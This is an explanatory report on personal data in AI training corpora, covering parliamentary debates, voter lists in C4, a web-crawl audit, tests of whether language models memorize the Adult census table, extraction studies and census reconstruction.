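People who comment on proposed regulations are another group. In the United States, they can comment on the government website Regulations.gov. The Common Pile takes only documents that agencies publish there, which should exclude most comments. This limit is sensible, although agencies may describe or quote comments when they explain a final rule.

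### What the compilers remove

Kandpal and colleagues used pattern-matching software to replace email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. They ran it on Hansard and Regulations.gov but not on their collection from the US Government Publishing Office, which contains the congressional hearings. They report no error rate for the software.

Langlais and colleagues looked for the same three items, along with bank account numbers and web addresses. Of the three teams, only they report how often their software works. With its standard settings, Microsoft's Presidio tool identified on average 55 to 60 percent of the texts that contained phone numbers. Extra patterns for different national formats raised this to 85 percent. The improved software would still miss about 15 percent of these texts, even though phone numbers are among the easier kinds of personal information to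 find.

They replaced what they found with realistic but invented values, so that a model would still learn what a phone number looks like. This gives some protection to people whose numbers were missed, since nobody can easily tell a real number from a fake. It also makes mistakes harder to find, because an auditor can't simply search for the numbers that remain.

The KL3M paper describes no removal of personal data, and none of its three legal tests covers such data. However, the project keeps the original of every document and links the processed text back to it, so someone who wanted a witness's testimony removed from the next version could at least find every copy.

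None of these methods targets names or illnesses. Deleting all names from debates would be a bad idea, because readers could no longer tell which minister made a promise. But the Dutch GPT-NL team did more than look for phone numbers, and other compilers can too.

Langlais and colleagues present their corpus as compliant with even the strictest AI regulation, including the European Union's. That claim seems too confident, because European data protection law applies to any information about an identifiable person. A name next to a diagnosis fits that description more clearly than an IP address does.

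### Copyright permission and privacy permission

Copyright covers the wording of a speech, and Parliament can license others to copy it. If the speech describes a patient, data protection law also protects that patient, and Parliament can't waive the patient's rights.

The UK's Open Parliament Licence lets anyone copy, adapt and commercially exploit parliamentary information if they credit the source, and those rights end automatically if they don't. But the licence does not cover the use of "personal data in the information", according to the text in SPDX's *United Kingdom Open Parliament Licence v3.0*. The National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information*, the general licence for UK public bodies, has the same exemption. The *OGL user guidance* from Bridgend County Borough Council in Wales gives the names and addresses of individuals as examples of such data. The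 National Archives' *UK Government Licensing Framework* also lists non-personal information as the material it covers.

The Common Pile lists all its UK debates under the Open Parliament Licence. For Northern Ireland this appears to be a mistake, since the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Open Government Licence for public sector information* puts the Assembly's data under the Open Government Licence. The difference has little practical effect, because both licences exclude personal data. That exclusion is more important, because Kandpal and colleagues define openly licensed text as text that people may use for any purpose, and by that definition parts of Hansard do not qualify.

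It's not obvious how far the exemption goes. The more sensible reading is that the licence neither permits nor forbids the use of personal data, so anyone who uses such data needs permission under data protection law. That should be fairly easy to establish for an MP's own speeches and votes, but much harder for a constituent's illness, because British and European law give health data extra protection. A very literal reading would exclude something on almost every page from the licence, because MPs' names and votes are personal data too.

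### A constituent's medical history

Suppose that in a 2011 debate on mental health services, an MP tells the Commons about Gareth Lunt, a school caretaker in her constituency, and reads from his letter. He has bipolar disorder, his clinic stopped his lithium by mistake, and he spent seven weeks in hospital. Lunt agreed to let her share this because he wanted the minister to fix the clinic.

The Common Pile treats the day's debates as one document, which the language filter keeps because it is in English. The personal data filter looks for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. It finds none in the passage about Lunt, so Lunt's name, job and diagnosis stay in the text. The software then cuts the debate into shorter sequences, and the model trains on the passage six times and may or may not memorize it.

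The Open Parliament Licence permits the developer to copy the MP's speech. Whether it also covers the letter is less certain, since Lunt wrote the letter and probably owns the copyright. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that openly licensed documents can contain quotations whose status is unclear. The licence does not cover Lunt's personal data.

The developer probably could not rely on Parliament's own legal protection. The *Freedom of Information Act 2000* exempted personal data from several data protection rules where this was necessary to avoid infringing the privileges of either House. Those rules were in a 1998 Act that has since been replaced, but the reasoning is still helpful. MPs must be able to speak freely, and Hansard must be able to report them. Requiring a developer to leave out Lunt's diagnosis seems unlikely to interfere with either. The developer would therefore need its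 own legal basis, and Lunt's agreement with his MP is unlikely to provide one because it concerned a debate about a clinic.

The training corpus is not the main threat to Lunt's privacy, and the extra harm it does is arguably small, since anyone who searches for his name can already find the speech in Hansard. Still, little would be lost by removing his name from the corpus, because the argument about lithium works just as well with "a constituent".

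Private individuals' names are easier to find in parliamentary debates than in court records because parliaments keep official lists of their members. A compiler could check names against the list and flag any others that appear near a phrase such as "my constituent" or a medical term. The software would flag some historical figures and miss some patients, so people would have to check a sample. The MP could more simply leave out Lunt's name when she speaks, but that wouldn't remove names from the debates since 1918 that are already in the corpus.

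## Voter registration lists in a web-crawled corpus

Researchers chose to put Hansard in the Common Pile and court opinions in the Pile of Law, but nobody makes such a choice for most sites in a web crawl. The people who turn a crawl into training data mostly filter it for language, quality and obscenity, so a public record can enter a corpus without anyone having thought about it, as two American voter lists did.

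The Washington Post (2023) analysed C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google made from an April 2019 Common Crawl scrape. Developers had used it to train models including Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA. The journalists ranked the corpus's websites by size, with help from researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, who had recreated it. Two private sites hosting copies of state voter databases were in the top 100. The Colorado site, coloradovoters.info, ranked 40th, ahead of Medium, which hosts tens of thousands of blogs and ranked 46th. The Florida site, flvoters.com, ranked 73rd.

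### What the ranking measures

The journalists began with 15.7 million web domains and merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site. A web analytics company could sort about 10 million of the remaining sites into categories, and the Post ranked those by how many tokens each contributed. A high rank therefore means that a site contributed a lot of text, not that many people visited it or that Google rated it highly.

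Sites in the corpus vary widely in size. Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, found that his software blog ranked 106,649th, roughly in the top 1 percent, with 189,767 tokens, about as much text as a long novel. Voter lists can be far longer because every voter adds an entry. If each entry takes 60 tokens, a list of a million voters contains 60 million tokens, more than 300 times as many as the blog.

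Google removed gibberish and duplicate text from C4 and filtered it with a list of 402 offensive terms and one emoji. These steps do not target names or home addresses. Readers cannot tell from the ranking how many voters appear in the corpus, because a crawl captures only a sample of pages.

The Post's analysis also doesn't show that any model memorized a voter's details, because the Post tested no models. A model is unlikely to memorize an address that appears only once in a huge corpus, although the same voter may also appear on other sites that republish the list.

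C4 also contained other registries. Its largest source was patents.google.com, which holds patents from around the world, and the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission was among its largest business sources. Patents name inventors, and company filings name directors. These people have at least sought a legal right or taken a job that comes with public disclosure, whereas the people on a voter list only wanted to vote.

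### What a voter file holds

The Washington Secretary of State's *Washington State Voter Registration Database* (2023) describes a file with 33 columns, including each voter's full name, year of birth, gender, home and mailing addresses, precinct, registration date, and the date they last voted. A second file, linked to the first by an ID number, has a row for each election in which a person voted. Neither file shows how anyone voted. One status code marks 17-year-olds who may vote in a primary because they will turn 18 by the November election, so the registration file can include children.

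The contents and price of voter registration lists vary widely between states. The table combines the Washington and Arizona rules with *Availability of Voter File Information*, a federal summary from the Election Assistance Commission. The summary is undated, so its prices may have changed.

| State | Main contents | Price of statewide file | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Name, addresses, party, birth year, voting history, and phone number and occupation if given | $516 | Political and election purposes; no commercial use or posting online |
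| Colorado | Name, address, party, birth year, voting history | $50 | Rated "open" |
| Florida | Voter data except confidential items such as Social Security numbers | Free | Rated "open" |
| South Carolina | Name, addresses, sex, race, full date of birth, phone number | $2,500 | Rated "open" |
| Washington | Name, addresses, gender, birth year, voting history | Free | Rated "open", but no advertising or solicitation |

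The Commission rates 30 states and the District of Columbia as "open", meaning there are effectively no restrictions on use. That label is rather loose, since even the least restrictive states generally prohibit commercial use, according to the same document, and Washington State can imprison people for misusing its file.

Price rarely protects voters either. Alabama charges $37,000 for its list, but under Arizona's fee formula, about 3 million records would cost $516, or less than 0.02 cents each. The Colorado and Florida lists that ended up in C4 were both cheap and open. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but a list is easiest to repost when it costs little and comes with few conditions.

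### How a condition gets lost

Washington prohibits using the voter file to send advertisements or requests for money by mail, though it allows any political use. An offender faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both, and owes each recipient $5 per item. Anyone who gets the file from the state must also take reasonable precautions against such use, and someone who fails to do so can share liability for another person's mailing. The ban on solicitation doesn't apply to training a model on the file, because training doesn't involve sending mail to anyone.

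Arizona's rule addresses the problem much more directly. The Arizona Legislature's *Precinct registers* statute forbids people who hold information from the voter lists to post it on the internet, with a narrow exception for access that election officials control. Breaking the rule is a felony. An Arizona list could still reach a model despite the ban.

1. A county official gives the list to a party chairman. The chairman receives it under the statute and has every reason to know the conditions.
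2. A party volunteer gets a copy and puts it on a website, which is illegal. The state has a fair chance of tracing the leak, because it knows who received the list.
3. A crawler copies the website. Its operator never asked Arizona for anything or agreed to any conditions, and the pages need not mention the statute.
4. A compiler filters the crawl for quality and keeps the voters' names and addresses. The compiler may never learn that the site was in the crawl.
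5. A developer trains a model on the finished corpus, several steps away from anyone who dealt with the county.

A term in an agreement with the chairman would generally bind only him, but Arizona's statute also applies to "any person in possession" of a list or a reproduction of one. Read literally, that includes the crawler's operator, the compiler and the developer. A compiler who offers the corpus for download would be posting the addresses again, and a chatbot company might be doing the same whenever its model output a voter's address.

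In practice, the law probably does little beyond the second step. Arizona would have to find its voters' data among millions of websites and then pursue a company that may be in another state or country and did not know what it had copied. The Election Assistance Commission points out that no technical barrier limits how people reuse a voter file or combine it with other data after its release. It also says that voter data for sale on the dark web usually come from the public file, though officials may suspect a breach.

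### What an audit of a web crawl found

The two voter sites were large enough to stand out in a list of domains. Personal information spread over many small pages is harder to find, because somebody has to open the files. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) did this for DataComp CommonPool in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. CommonPool is a collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, which its compilers drew from Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022 and released in 2023 for training image models. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

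The researchers worked with a random 0.1 percent of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to extract any text from the images and Microsoft's Presidio, which the Common Corpus team had also tried, to flag possible personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of characters for identity or account numbers, so the researchers inspected flagged images themselves and counted only those they could confirm.

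They found credit cards with names and security codes, US driving licences, Social Security numbers, passports and birth certificates. One photograph showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

Governments issued many of these documents but did not necessarily publish them. For example, someone seems to have posted on social media a military document containing their own Social Security number. CommonPool's copy came from a different image site, so deleting the post would not have removed it. Birth certificates are a partial exception, since US states often let the public see them, and most of those in the sample belonged to celebrities. The audit is therefore better evidence about web crawling in general than about public registers.

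Hong and colleagues' best-known estimate concerns résumés. A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 were still available to download. The researchers discarded illegible and fake documents, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and kept the 168 résumés for which a public profile or news item matched the name and at least three other details.

Since the sample was a thousandth of the collection, 168 confirmed résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. The count would vary somewhat between random samples, and for a rare item the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, which is 13 here. Hong and colleagues gave a range of 136,000 to 200,000, or about two and a half standard errors either way. A 95 percent range normally uses about two, but they widened theirs because they were making several estimates at once. They emphasise the lower end of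 the range, at least 136,000.

This is a careful estimate of the number of images, not the number of people. Twenty of the 168 résumés had copies on several image sites, so some people are probably counted more than once across the full collection. But the search focused on English and left out anyone without a findable profile, so the true number of résumés is likely higher. Some résumés also included other people's details, such as referees' phone numbers or children's dates of birth.

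CommonPool's main privacy filter was software that detected faces for the download script to blur. Hong and colleagues tested it by running Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images. Amazon's detector found faces in 1,445 images where the filter had found none. On inspection, 854 of these showed real people, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. That is 0.854 percent of the sample, or an estimated 109 million images in the full collection, with a range of 100 to 119 million.

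Most of the missed faces were tiny, so many of these people would be hard to recognise from the image alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed a child. The compilers had reported that blurring faces in the training images had little effect on how well models did in their tests. Even so, users could turn off the blurring, and the compilers had not used software to remove email addresses or Social Security numbers from the captions.

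Websites also changed after the crawl. CommonPool lists web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. About a fifth of the images in the sample were no longer available in April 2025. One site, which accounts for about 0.4 percent of CommonPool (some 50 million samples), now has a login page, and it is hard to tell whether the site had one when it was crawled. In either case, users who downloaded the images earlier may still have them.

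### Is public information free to reuse?

Defenders of training on public records argue that the important decision came earlier, when a legislature or an official chose to release them. A coalition of Californian business groups made this case in 2026 against a bill to protect more published information, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435* (2026) analysis. The groups argued that once information is lawfully public, a person's privacy interest in it shrinks and the public's interest in using it grows. They said that officials have already weighed privacy against openness and removed sensitive identifiers, and that a business can't investigate how every fact became public. They also relied on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, including the right to receive information.

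The opposing view draws most on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, each setting has its own norms about who may pass what information to whom, and a new use of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Judging a case therefore requires asking whom the information is about, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms, rather than only whether it is public or private.

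In Arizona, the county sends voters' names, addresses and party preferences to parties and campaigns on the condition that they use them for elections. Training on the list puts the same information in the hands of an AI company without that condition. Checking only whether the information was already public will miss this change. Justin Sherman, a Duke University professor who studies data brokers, made a similar point about the voter-search website VoteRef, telling 404 Media that "digitizing and aggregating data meaningfully changes the privacy context".

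For voter lists, states have written down many of the norms that contextual integrity depends on. This partly answers the objection that such norms are vague and that nobody has agreed on any for model training. Strict norms could also block good uses that officials never planned, such as a newspaper's search for errors in the voter rolls, but Arizona lets journalists use details for news gathering that it withholds from most people, such as full birth dates. The business groups argue that everyone should respect the balance officials struck at release, but that balance included limits on use, so their argument counts against them.

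A better defence of developers is that training on a voter's address doesn't disclose it to anyone if the model can't reproduce it. In that case it's hard to say which norm the developer broke, so testing for memorization is important. But this defence doesn't apply to releasing an open corpus, because anyone who downloads it gets the original addresses.

The theory also has different implications for different documents. A person who puts a résumé online wants strangers to read it, though probably not to build a dataset from it. The claim that people made the information public themselves therefore has some force for résumés, but it has none for voter lists, because voters did not publish them.

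### California's exemption

The California Consumer Privacy Act, adopted in 2018, was the first comprehensive state privacy law in the United States. It lets residents ask a business what personal information it holds about them, have some of it deleted, and stop its sale. These rights do not cover publicly available information, which the act excludes from its definition of "personal information".

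The Act's original text contained a rule much like contextual integrity. It exempted government records unless a business used them for a purpose "not compatible with the purpose for which the data is maintained". Under that rule, a Californian could have argued that elections and model training are incompatible purposes. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 874* (2019) deleted the condition before the Act took effect in January 2020. Hong and colleagues describe California's exemption as if a use still had to fit the purpose of publication, but the law has had no such requirement for government records since the amendment.

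In 2020 the state's voters widened the exemption through a ballot measure. It now covers three groups of information:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public;
- information from someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience.

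Hong and colleagues argue that indiscriminate scraping fails the reasonable-belief test because the software can't determine whether the person in a photograph meant it to be public. Their argument is persuasive for family photos and résumés, but it doesn't help registered voters, because the exemption for government records contains no such test. The exemption may be open to dispute for a list that somebody posted illegally, because the county's release was lawful but the website's was not, and the statute doesn't specify which one counts.

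SB 435, the 2026 bill that the business groups opposed, would have removed the words about reasonable belief and deleted the third group, but it would not have changed the part on government records. According to LegiScan's *CA SB435* page, the Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. The legislative session ended on 31 August, so the exemption stands. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed AB 1542, a separate bill on sensitive personal information.

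Even without the exemption, the Act would give voters limited help. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, which leaves out nonprofits such as Common Crawl and most academic compilers. The right to deletion, as the committee described it in June 2026, covers information that a business collected from the person, not a voter list that a developer scraped from a website. Lawmakers voted in August to extend that right, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026). But a right to delete personal information still does not cover records that the Act does not count as personal information.

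Byte Back's *How do the CPRA, CPA, VCDPA treat publicly available information* (2022) found comparable exemptions in Colorado's and Virginia's privacy laws, so the Coloradans whose details were in C4 can expect little protection from their state's law. Oregon also exempts government records. European data protection law has no general exemption for public information.

Hong and colleagues propose a new definition for state legislatures to adopt. It keeps the exemption for government records but removes it for data that a business scrapes on a large scale, unless the business can show that the person knowingly published the data for unrestricted reuse and that the website allowed scraping. A developer who scraped coloradovoters.info could hardly show that. The proposal would do more for voters than SB 435, but a developer who bought the same names and addresses from Colorado for $50 could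 still claim the exemption.

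## What models memorized from a census extract

The Washington Post found two voter lists in C4 but did not test whether any model could repeat them. To test what a model memorized from a public record, researchers need the record's exact text to compare with the model's output. Several teams have used the Adult dataset for this, a table of anonymous people drawn from US Census Bureau data.

### The Adult dataset

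Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi published the Adult dataset in 1996 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free collection of datasets. It is microdata, with one row for each person and no names. It has 32,561 rows for training prediction software and 16,281 for testing it. The usual task is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Adult became one of the most popular tables in machine learning, and people have posted copies across the web. In 2021 researchers argued that the field should retire it, but it is still a common benchmark for language models. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) criticises five papers for testing models on public tables like it without checking whether the models had already trained on them.

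Here is an invented row in Adult's format:

`44, Private, 187306, Some-college, 10, Divorced, Craft-repair, Unmarried, White, Female, 0, 0, 38, United-States, <=50K`

This woman is 44, works for a private employer, went to college without getting a degree, and does craft or repair work for 38 hours a week. The two zeros are her capital gains and losses. 187306 is her survey weight, roughly the number of people in the population she represents. Survey weights are nearly unique and almost unrelated to the other fields, so a model can't infer one from the rest of the row.

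### Four tests

In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models did well on popular tables because they had memorized them. People usually share such tables as CSV files, which are plain text with commas between the values, so a table can enter a pretraining corpus like any other document. The researchers devised four tests, and the table shows what a correct answer would be if the invented row were in the file.

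| Test | What the model receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Header | The first few rows of the file, ending just before the invented row | The invented row, exactly as in the file |
| Row completion | Several consecutive rows from a random place in the file, ending just before the invented row | The invented row, exactly as in the file |
| Feature completion | The invented row without its survey weight | 187306 |
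| First token | The same rows as in the row completion test | The start of the woman's age |

The first token is often easy to guess, so the researchers compared each model's score with the scores of simple statistical predictors. The other tests are much harder to pass by chance. Adult's rows are in random order, so earlier rows don't help a model predict the next one. A model would have to have memorized the rows to complete them correctly again and again.

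### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Bordt and colleagues ran the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The table lists the GPT-3.5 result first and the GPT-4 result second.

| Dataset | Reproduced opening rows | Random rows completed | Missing values completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes, yes | 0 and 0 of 250 | Survey weight: 0 and 0 of 250 |
| ACS Income | No, no | 0 and 0 of 25 | Occupation: 2 and 2 of 25 |
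| Diabetes | Yes, yes | 18 and 79 of 250 | Family history score: 237 and 243 of 250 |
| Titanic | Yes, yes | 194 and 222 of 250 | Passenger's name: 238 and 236 of 250 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both reproduced the opening rows of the Adult dataset, but there was no evidence that either had memorized rows chosen at random. On the first-token test, GPT-3.5 was right 24 percent of the time and GPT-4 27 percent, compared with 26 percent for the best simple predictor.

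The researchers built ACS Income, a newer table in the style of Adult, from the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey. Neither model showed evidence of having memorized it, which was expected because the data were so recent and the researchers had made the file themselves. The result is useful mainly as a check that the tests don't find memorization everywhere, and it provides little evidence about how well the Census Bureau protects its newer data.

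In an earlier version of the study, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) suggested that a model might know the top of a file and not the middle because of how programmers share their work. People who analyse a table often begin by printing its first few rows, then post their work online with those rows in it. A web search for the opening rows of a popular table often finds copies, while a search for random rows usually doesn't.

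A table's size probably affects memorization too. The models had memorized random rows from Iris and Wine, two classic tables with 150 and 178 rows, but not from Adult or from a table of Californian housing with 20,640 rows. The Diabetes result is more worrying for public bodies, since a US government health institute collected those data from patients.

A separate experiment supports the finding on Adult. Bordt and colleagues changed digits slightly and altered names and other unique identifiers, then asked GPT-4 to make the usual prediction for each table. Its accuracy stayed at 81 percent on Adult but fell from 96 to 82 percent on Titanic, which suggests that it had been recognising passengers.

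The study also included a table of FICO credit records that people can download only after signing a data usage agreement. Both models correctly gave the table's column names, but neither reproduced its opening rows. Bordt and colleagues thought the registration step might have kept the file out of the training data. One table isn't enough to prove that, but registration is easy for a statistical office to try.

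### Rows that are almost real

Bordt, Nori and Caruana also asked the models to generate rows for Adult, giving them only the dataset's name and column headings. None of GPT-3.5's rows exactly copied a real one, but the closest real row matched the generated row on an average of 13.3 of 15 fields, which looks like memorization with a few errors.

The comparison with real rows suggests that GPT-3.5's near matches reflect common patterns in the data rather than memorized rows. On average, a real row in Adult agrees with its closest other row on 12.7 of 15 fields. Many people in the table work for private employers, were born in the United States and have no capital gains or losses, and the education number repeats the category before it. Anyone who knows these patterns can invent a person who resembles somebody in the table on almost everything except the survey weight, which GPT-3.5 consistently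 got wrong.

GPT-3.5's rows matched slightly better than real ones, probably because it favoured common values and left out many of the unusual people. GPT-4 did copy real rows in 11.4 percent of its attempts, but these were mostly repeats of the file's first ten rows.

A model's score on a test of public records, such as 13.3 out of 15, means little unless it is compared with the score a good guesser would get.

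### What a failed test can miss

All four tests are much better at confirming memorization than at ruling it out. A model that correctly outputs a long run of unpredictable numbers has almost certainly stored them, but a model that fails may still have stored the row and might produce it with a different prompt. Bordt and colleagues acknowledged this and said they could not estimate how often their tests missed memorization.

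Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, give some evidence that the tests are not sensitive enough. They ran them on six newer open models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and none completed a random row of Adult or a missing value in 250 attempts. They then used multiple-choice questions. Some hid about a fifth of the columns in a real row and offered five sets of values to fill the gaps, while others showed five complete rows and asked which was real. All six models in the final comparison, five of which were also in the earlier tests, did significantly better on Adult than random guessing.

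However, a model can beat random guessing without having trained on Adult. If the hidden columns include sex and the visible ones include "Husband", it can rule out some of the answers. Silvestri and colleagues therefore treat such a result as the weakest evidence of exposure and give more weight to models that also beat statistical predictors. Their method found no sign of exposure in four of the eight public tables or in an artificial one, so it doesn't flag everything. The Adult result shows that the models had learned something useful about the dataset, but not that they had stored any particular person's row. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports a similar case, in which Qwen2.5-32B described Adult and its purpose without reproducing the exact column headings.

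Larger open models gave much the same results as GPT-4. Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, for example, reproduced Adult's opening rows but not random ones. Küken, Purucker and Hutter ran three of the tests on four other models in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data* (2024). They discarded 8 of 35 public tables because at least one model scored 50 percent or more on one test. That threshold is rather crude, since a model can get half the first tokens right in a table where most rows begin alike.

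### What makes a model memorize a record

Repetition and model size are the best-established causes of memorization. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger and when passages are repeated more often in the data.

These effects are hard to measure in a commercial model because outsiders don't know how often a text appeared in its training data. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own Hubble models and inserting chosen texts into the training data up to 256 times. They also held some texts back to tell memorization from good guessing. The inserted texts included the opening sentences of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which contain biographical details about the people who brought them.

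The researchers then gave the models part of a biography and asked for a missing detail. When the prompt contained most of the other facts, their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, was almost always right about texts it had trained on 16 times. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. So the people most able to extract a secret are those who already know a lot about the case, such as a former spouse or an opposing party.

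Other details of training mattered as well:

- **Corpus size.** The same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.
- **Timing.** A smaller model that received the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. When it received them only in the last quarter, it memorized more than usual.
- **Wording.** Models could still supply personal details when the training data contained different paraphrases of a biography instead of exact copies.

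The Common Pile's compilers repeated Hansard about twelve times when training a model, which is close to the 16 copies in the Hubble experiment. But their corpus was at least ten times larger than Hubble's, which should weaken the effect of repetition, and nobody has published a test of how much their model memorized about constituents.

### Extraction results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly tested books and encyclopedia articles. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, in which a model receives the first 50 tokens of a training passage and must output the next 50 exactly.

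Short answers are easy to get right without memorizing anything, because the probability that a model outputs a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct token, it completes a 10-token answer 35 percent of the time but a 50-token answer only 0.5 percent of the time.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after that data ended. With 10-token answers, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages and about 1.84 percent of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token answers, the figures were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, and the 0.04 percent came from a single passage that turned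 out to have been in the training data.

This complicates research on personal information, because most personal details are short. If a model completes a sentence about Anna Dorn's health with "depression", it may have memorized the judgment or picked a common illness. To tell which, researchers need to ask the model the same question about comparable people whose records were not in the training data.

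Measured memorization was much higher for popular books than for Wikipedia. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on books from its training data and compared each with a newer book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller that was also in its training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) likewise found large differences between books. Larger models generally memorized more, and newer versions of Llama typically memorized more than older ones of similar size.

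Much of what a model has memorized is very unlikely to appear in its output, however. If a passage has probability *p*, the chance of getting it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the least probable passages that Cooper and colleagues count as memorized in *The Da Vinci Code*, a 95 percent chance would require about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3 percent of the book could be extracted within 100,000 attempts.

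OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Researchers use open models because they can calculate these probabilities directly, which companies rarely allow for their best systems. The trend in model size suggests that newer systems store more, but larger training corpora tend to reduce how much a model stores of any one document.

### Tests on court records and names

The Hubble experiment comes closest to a direct test on court text, but it used models built for research. No one appears to have published measurements of how much of a real collection of judgments, a voter list or a company register a commercial model can reproduce.

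*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence about memorization. It compared how accurately models classified court decisions from before and after their training data ended. The models were 0.3 to 3 percentage points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, but the gap did not follow the pattern that memorization would produce. This is mildly reassuring, though a model could memorize a litigant's name without getting any better at classifying cases by subject.

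Some legal researchers disguise the cases they use because models may already have seen them. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) describes changing the names of people and organisations in 500 US appeals because models have "almost certainly seen" the originals. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaces case names and citations for a similar reason.

The best evidence that models memorize names in a table comes from the Titanic dataset. GPT-3.5 supplied the correct name 238 times out of 250 when given a passenger's other details, such as age and ticket number. This harmed nobody because the passengers are long dead. But if a model memorized a list of living people equally well, anyone could use it to look up a name from a description. Models are less likely to memorize full voter lists because, like Adult, they are very long and people seldom repost them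 row by row.

### Nameless rows and named sentences

If a model outputs the invented row from Adult, nobody can tell who the woman is from the row alone. They would need another source that gives names along with details such as age, occupation and marital status, and many women would probably fit. The survey weight singles out her row, but her neighbours and employer don't know it. Reconstructing individual rows from published census tables is dangerous because those rows can also be linked to sources that give names. For Adult, a model's copy adds very little risk, because anybody can download the original.

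A sentence from a court judgment can do harm without being linked to other records, for example if a model repeats that Anna Dorn, a night nurse, suffered from depression. Removing names helps, but someone with a search engine may still identify the person an anonymous judgment describes.

A low average rate of memorization is therefore more reassuring for a statistical office than for a court. If a model could reproduce 0.7 percent of passages from judgments, roughly the rate for Wikipedia, it could reproduce about 7,000 out of every million. The true rate for judgments may well be lower, since most of them have fewer copies online. But the cases with the most copies tend to be those that newspapers and legal blogs covered, and those may be the ones that the people involved would most like others to forget.

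### Deduplication

Repetition drives memorization, so removing extra copies before training should reduce it. Wei and colleagues recommend this, although they did not measure the effect of deduplication. In their tests of repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus began to show verbatim memorization of Wikipedia passages only at 16 copies, though a more sensitive measure detected a trace at four. In that setting, reducing 16 copies to one would have removed the detectable verbatim memorization.

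Real records are harder to deduplicate. A judgment may appear on the court's website, on three commercial sites with different headings, and in a dozen news reports that retell the facts. Searching for identical documents will miss most of these versions. Searching for similar passages should catch the commercial copies but not the news reports, and the paraphrase experiment suggests that a model can learn the same personal details from retellings.

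Adult's opening rows are similarly hard to remove because they appear inside many programmers' notebooks, each of which is a different document. A developer would have to search for passages repeated across documents, which takes more computing power than comparing whole files. Deduplication also achieves less if developers then train on the cleaned text several times.

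## The 2026 ban on statistical noise at the US Census Bureau

The Adult dataset contains one row for each person by design, but the US Census Bureau mostly publishes totals, such as the number of women over 65 in a town. Someone who collects enough totals about a small place can sometimes reconstruct a row for each resident, even though a single total doesn't seem to describe anyone in particular. For decades, one of the Bureau's main defences against this was to change some of the data at random before publication. The US Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned this practice on 4 June 2026.

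### From totals to a household

Suppose a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes census figures, contains a single household, and the Bureau publishes these statistics about it. The figures are invented for this example, and ages are in whole years.

| Published statistic | Value | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3 | The ages belong to three people |
| Female residents | 2 | One resident is male |
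| Mean age | 30 | The three ages add up to 90 |
| Mean age of female residents | 20 | The female ages add up to 40, so the male is 50 |
| Median age | 33 | The older female is 33, so the younger is 7 |
| White residents; Asian residents | 1; 2 | Two residents are Asian |
| Asian males | 0 | The man is white and both females are Asian |

Only one household fits: a white man of 50, an Asian woman of 33 and an Asian girl of 7. None of the statistics gives the girl's age, but together they determine it. A block with 40 residents has far more unknowns, but it also appears in many more tables. Software can treat every published number as an equation and search for a set of people that satisfies them all, which statisticians call a reconstruction.

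### The experiment on the 2010 census

The Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 census, and John Abowd, then its chief scientist, announced the results in 2019. His team used only published tables to produce a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people in the count. They compared these records with the confidential originals. All five items were right for 46 percent of the population, and for 71 percent if age could be off by one year.

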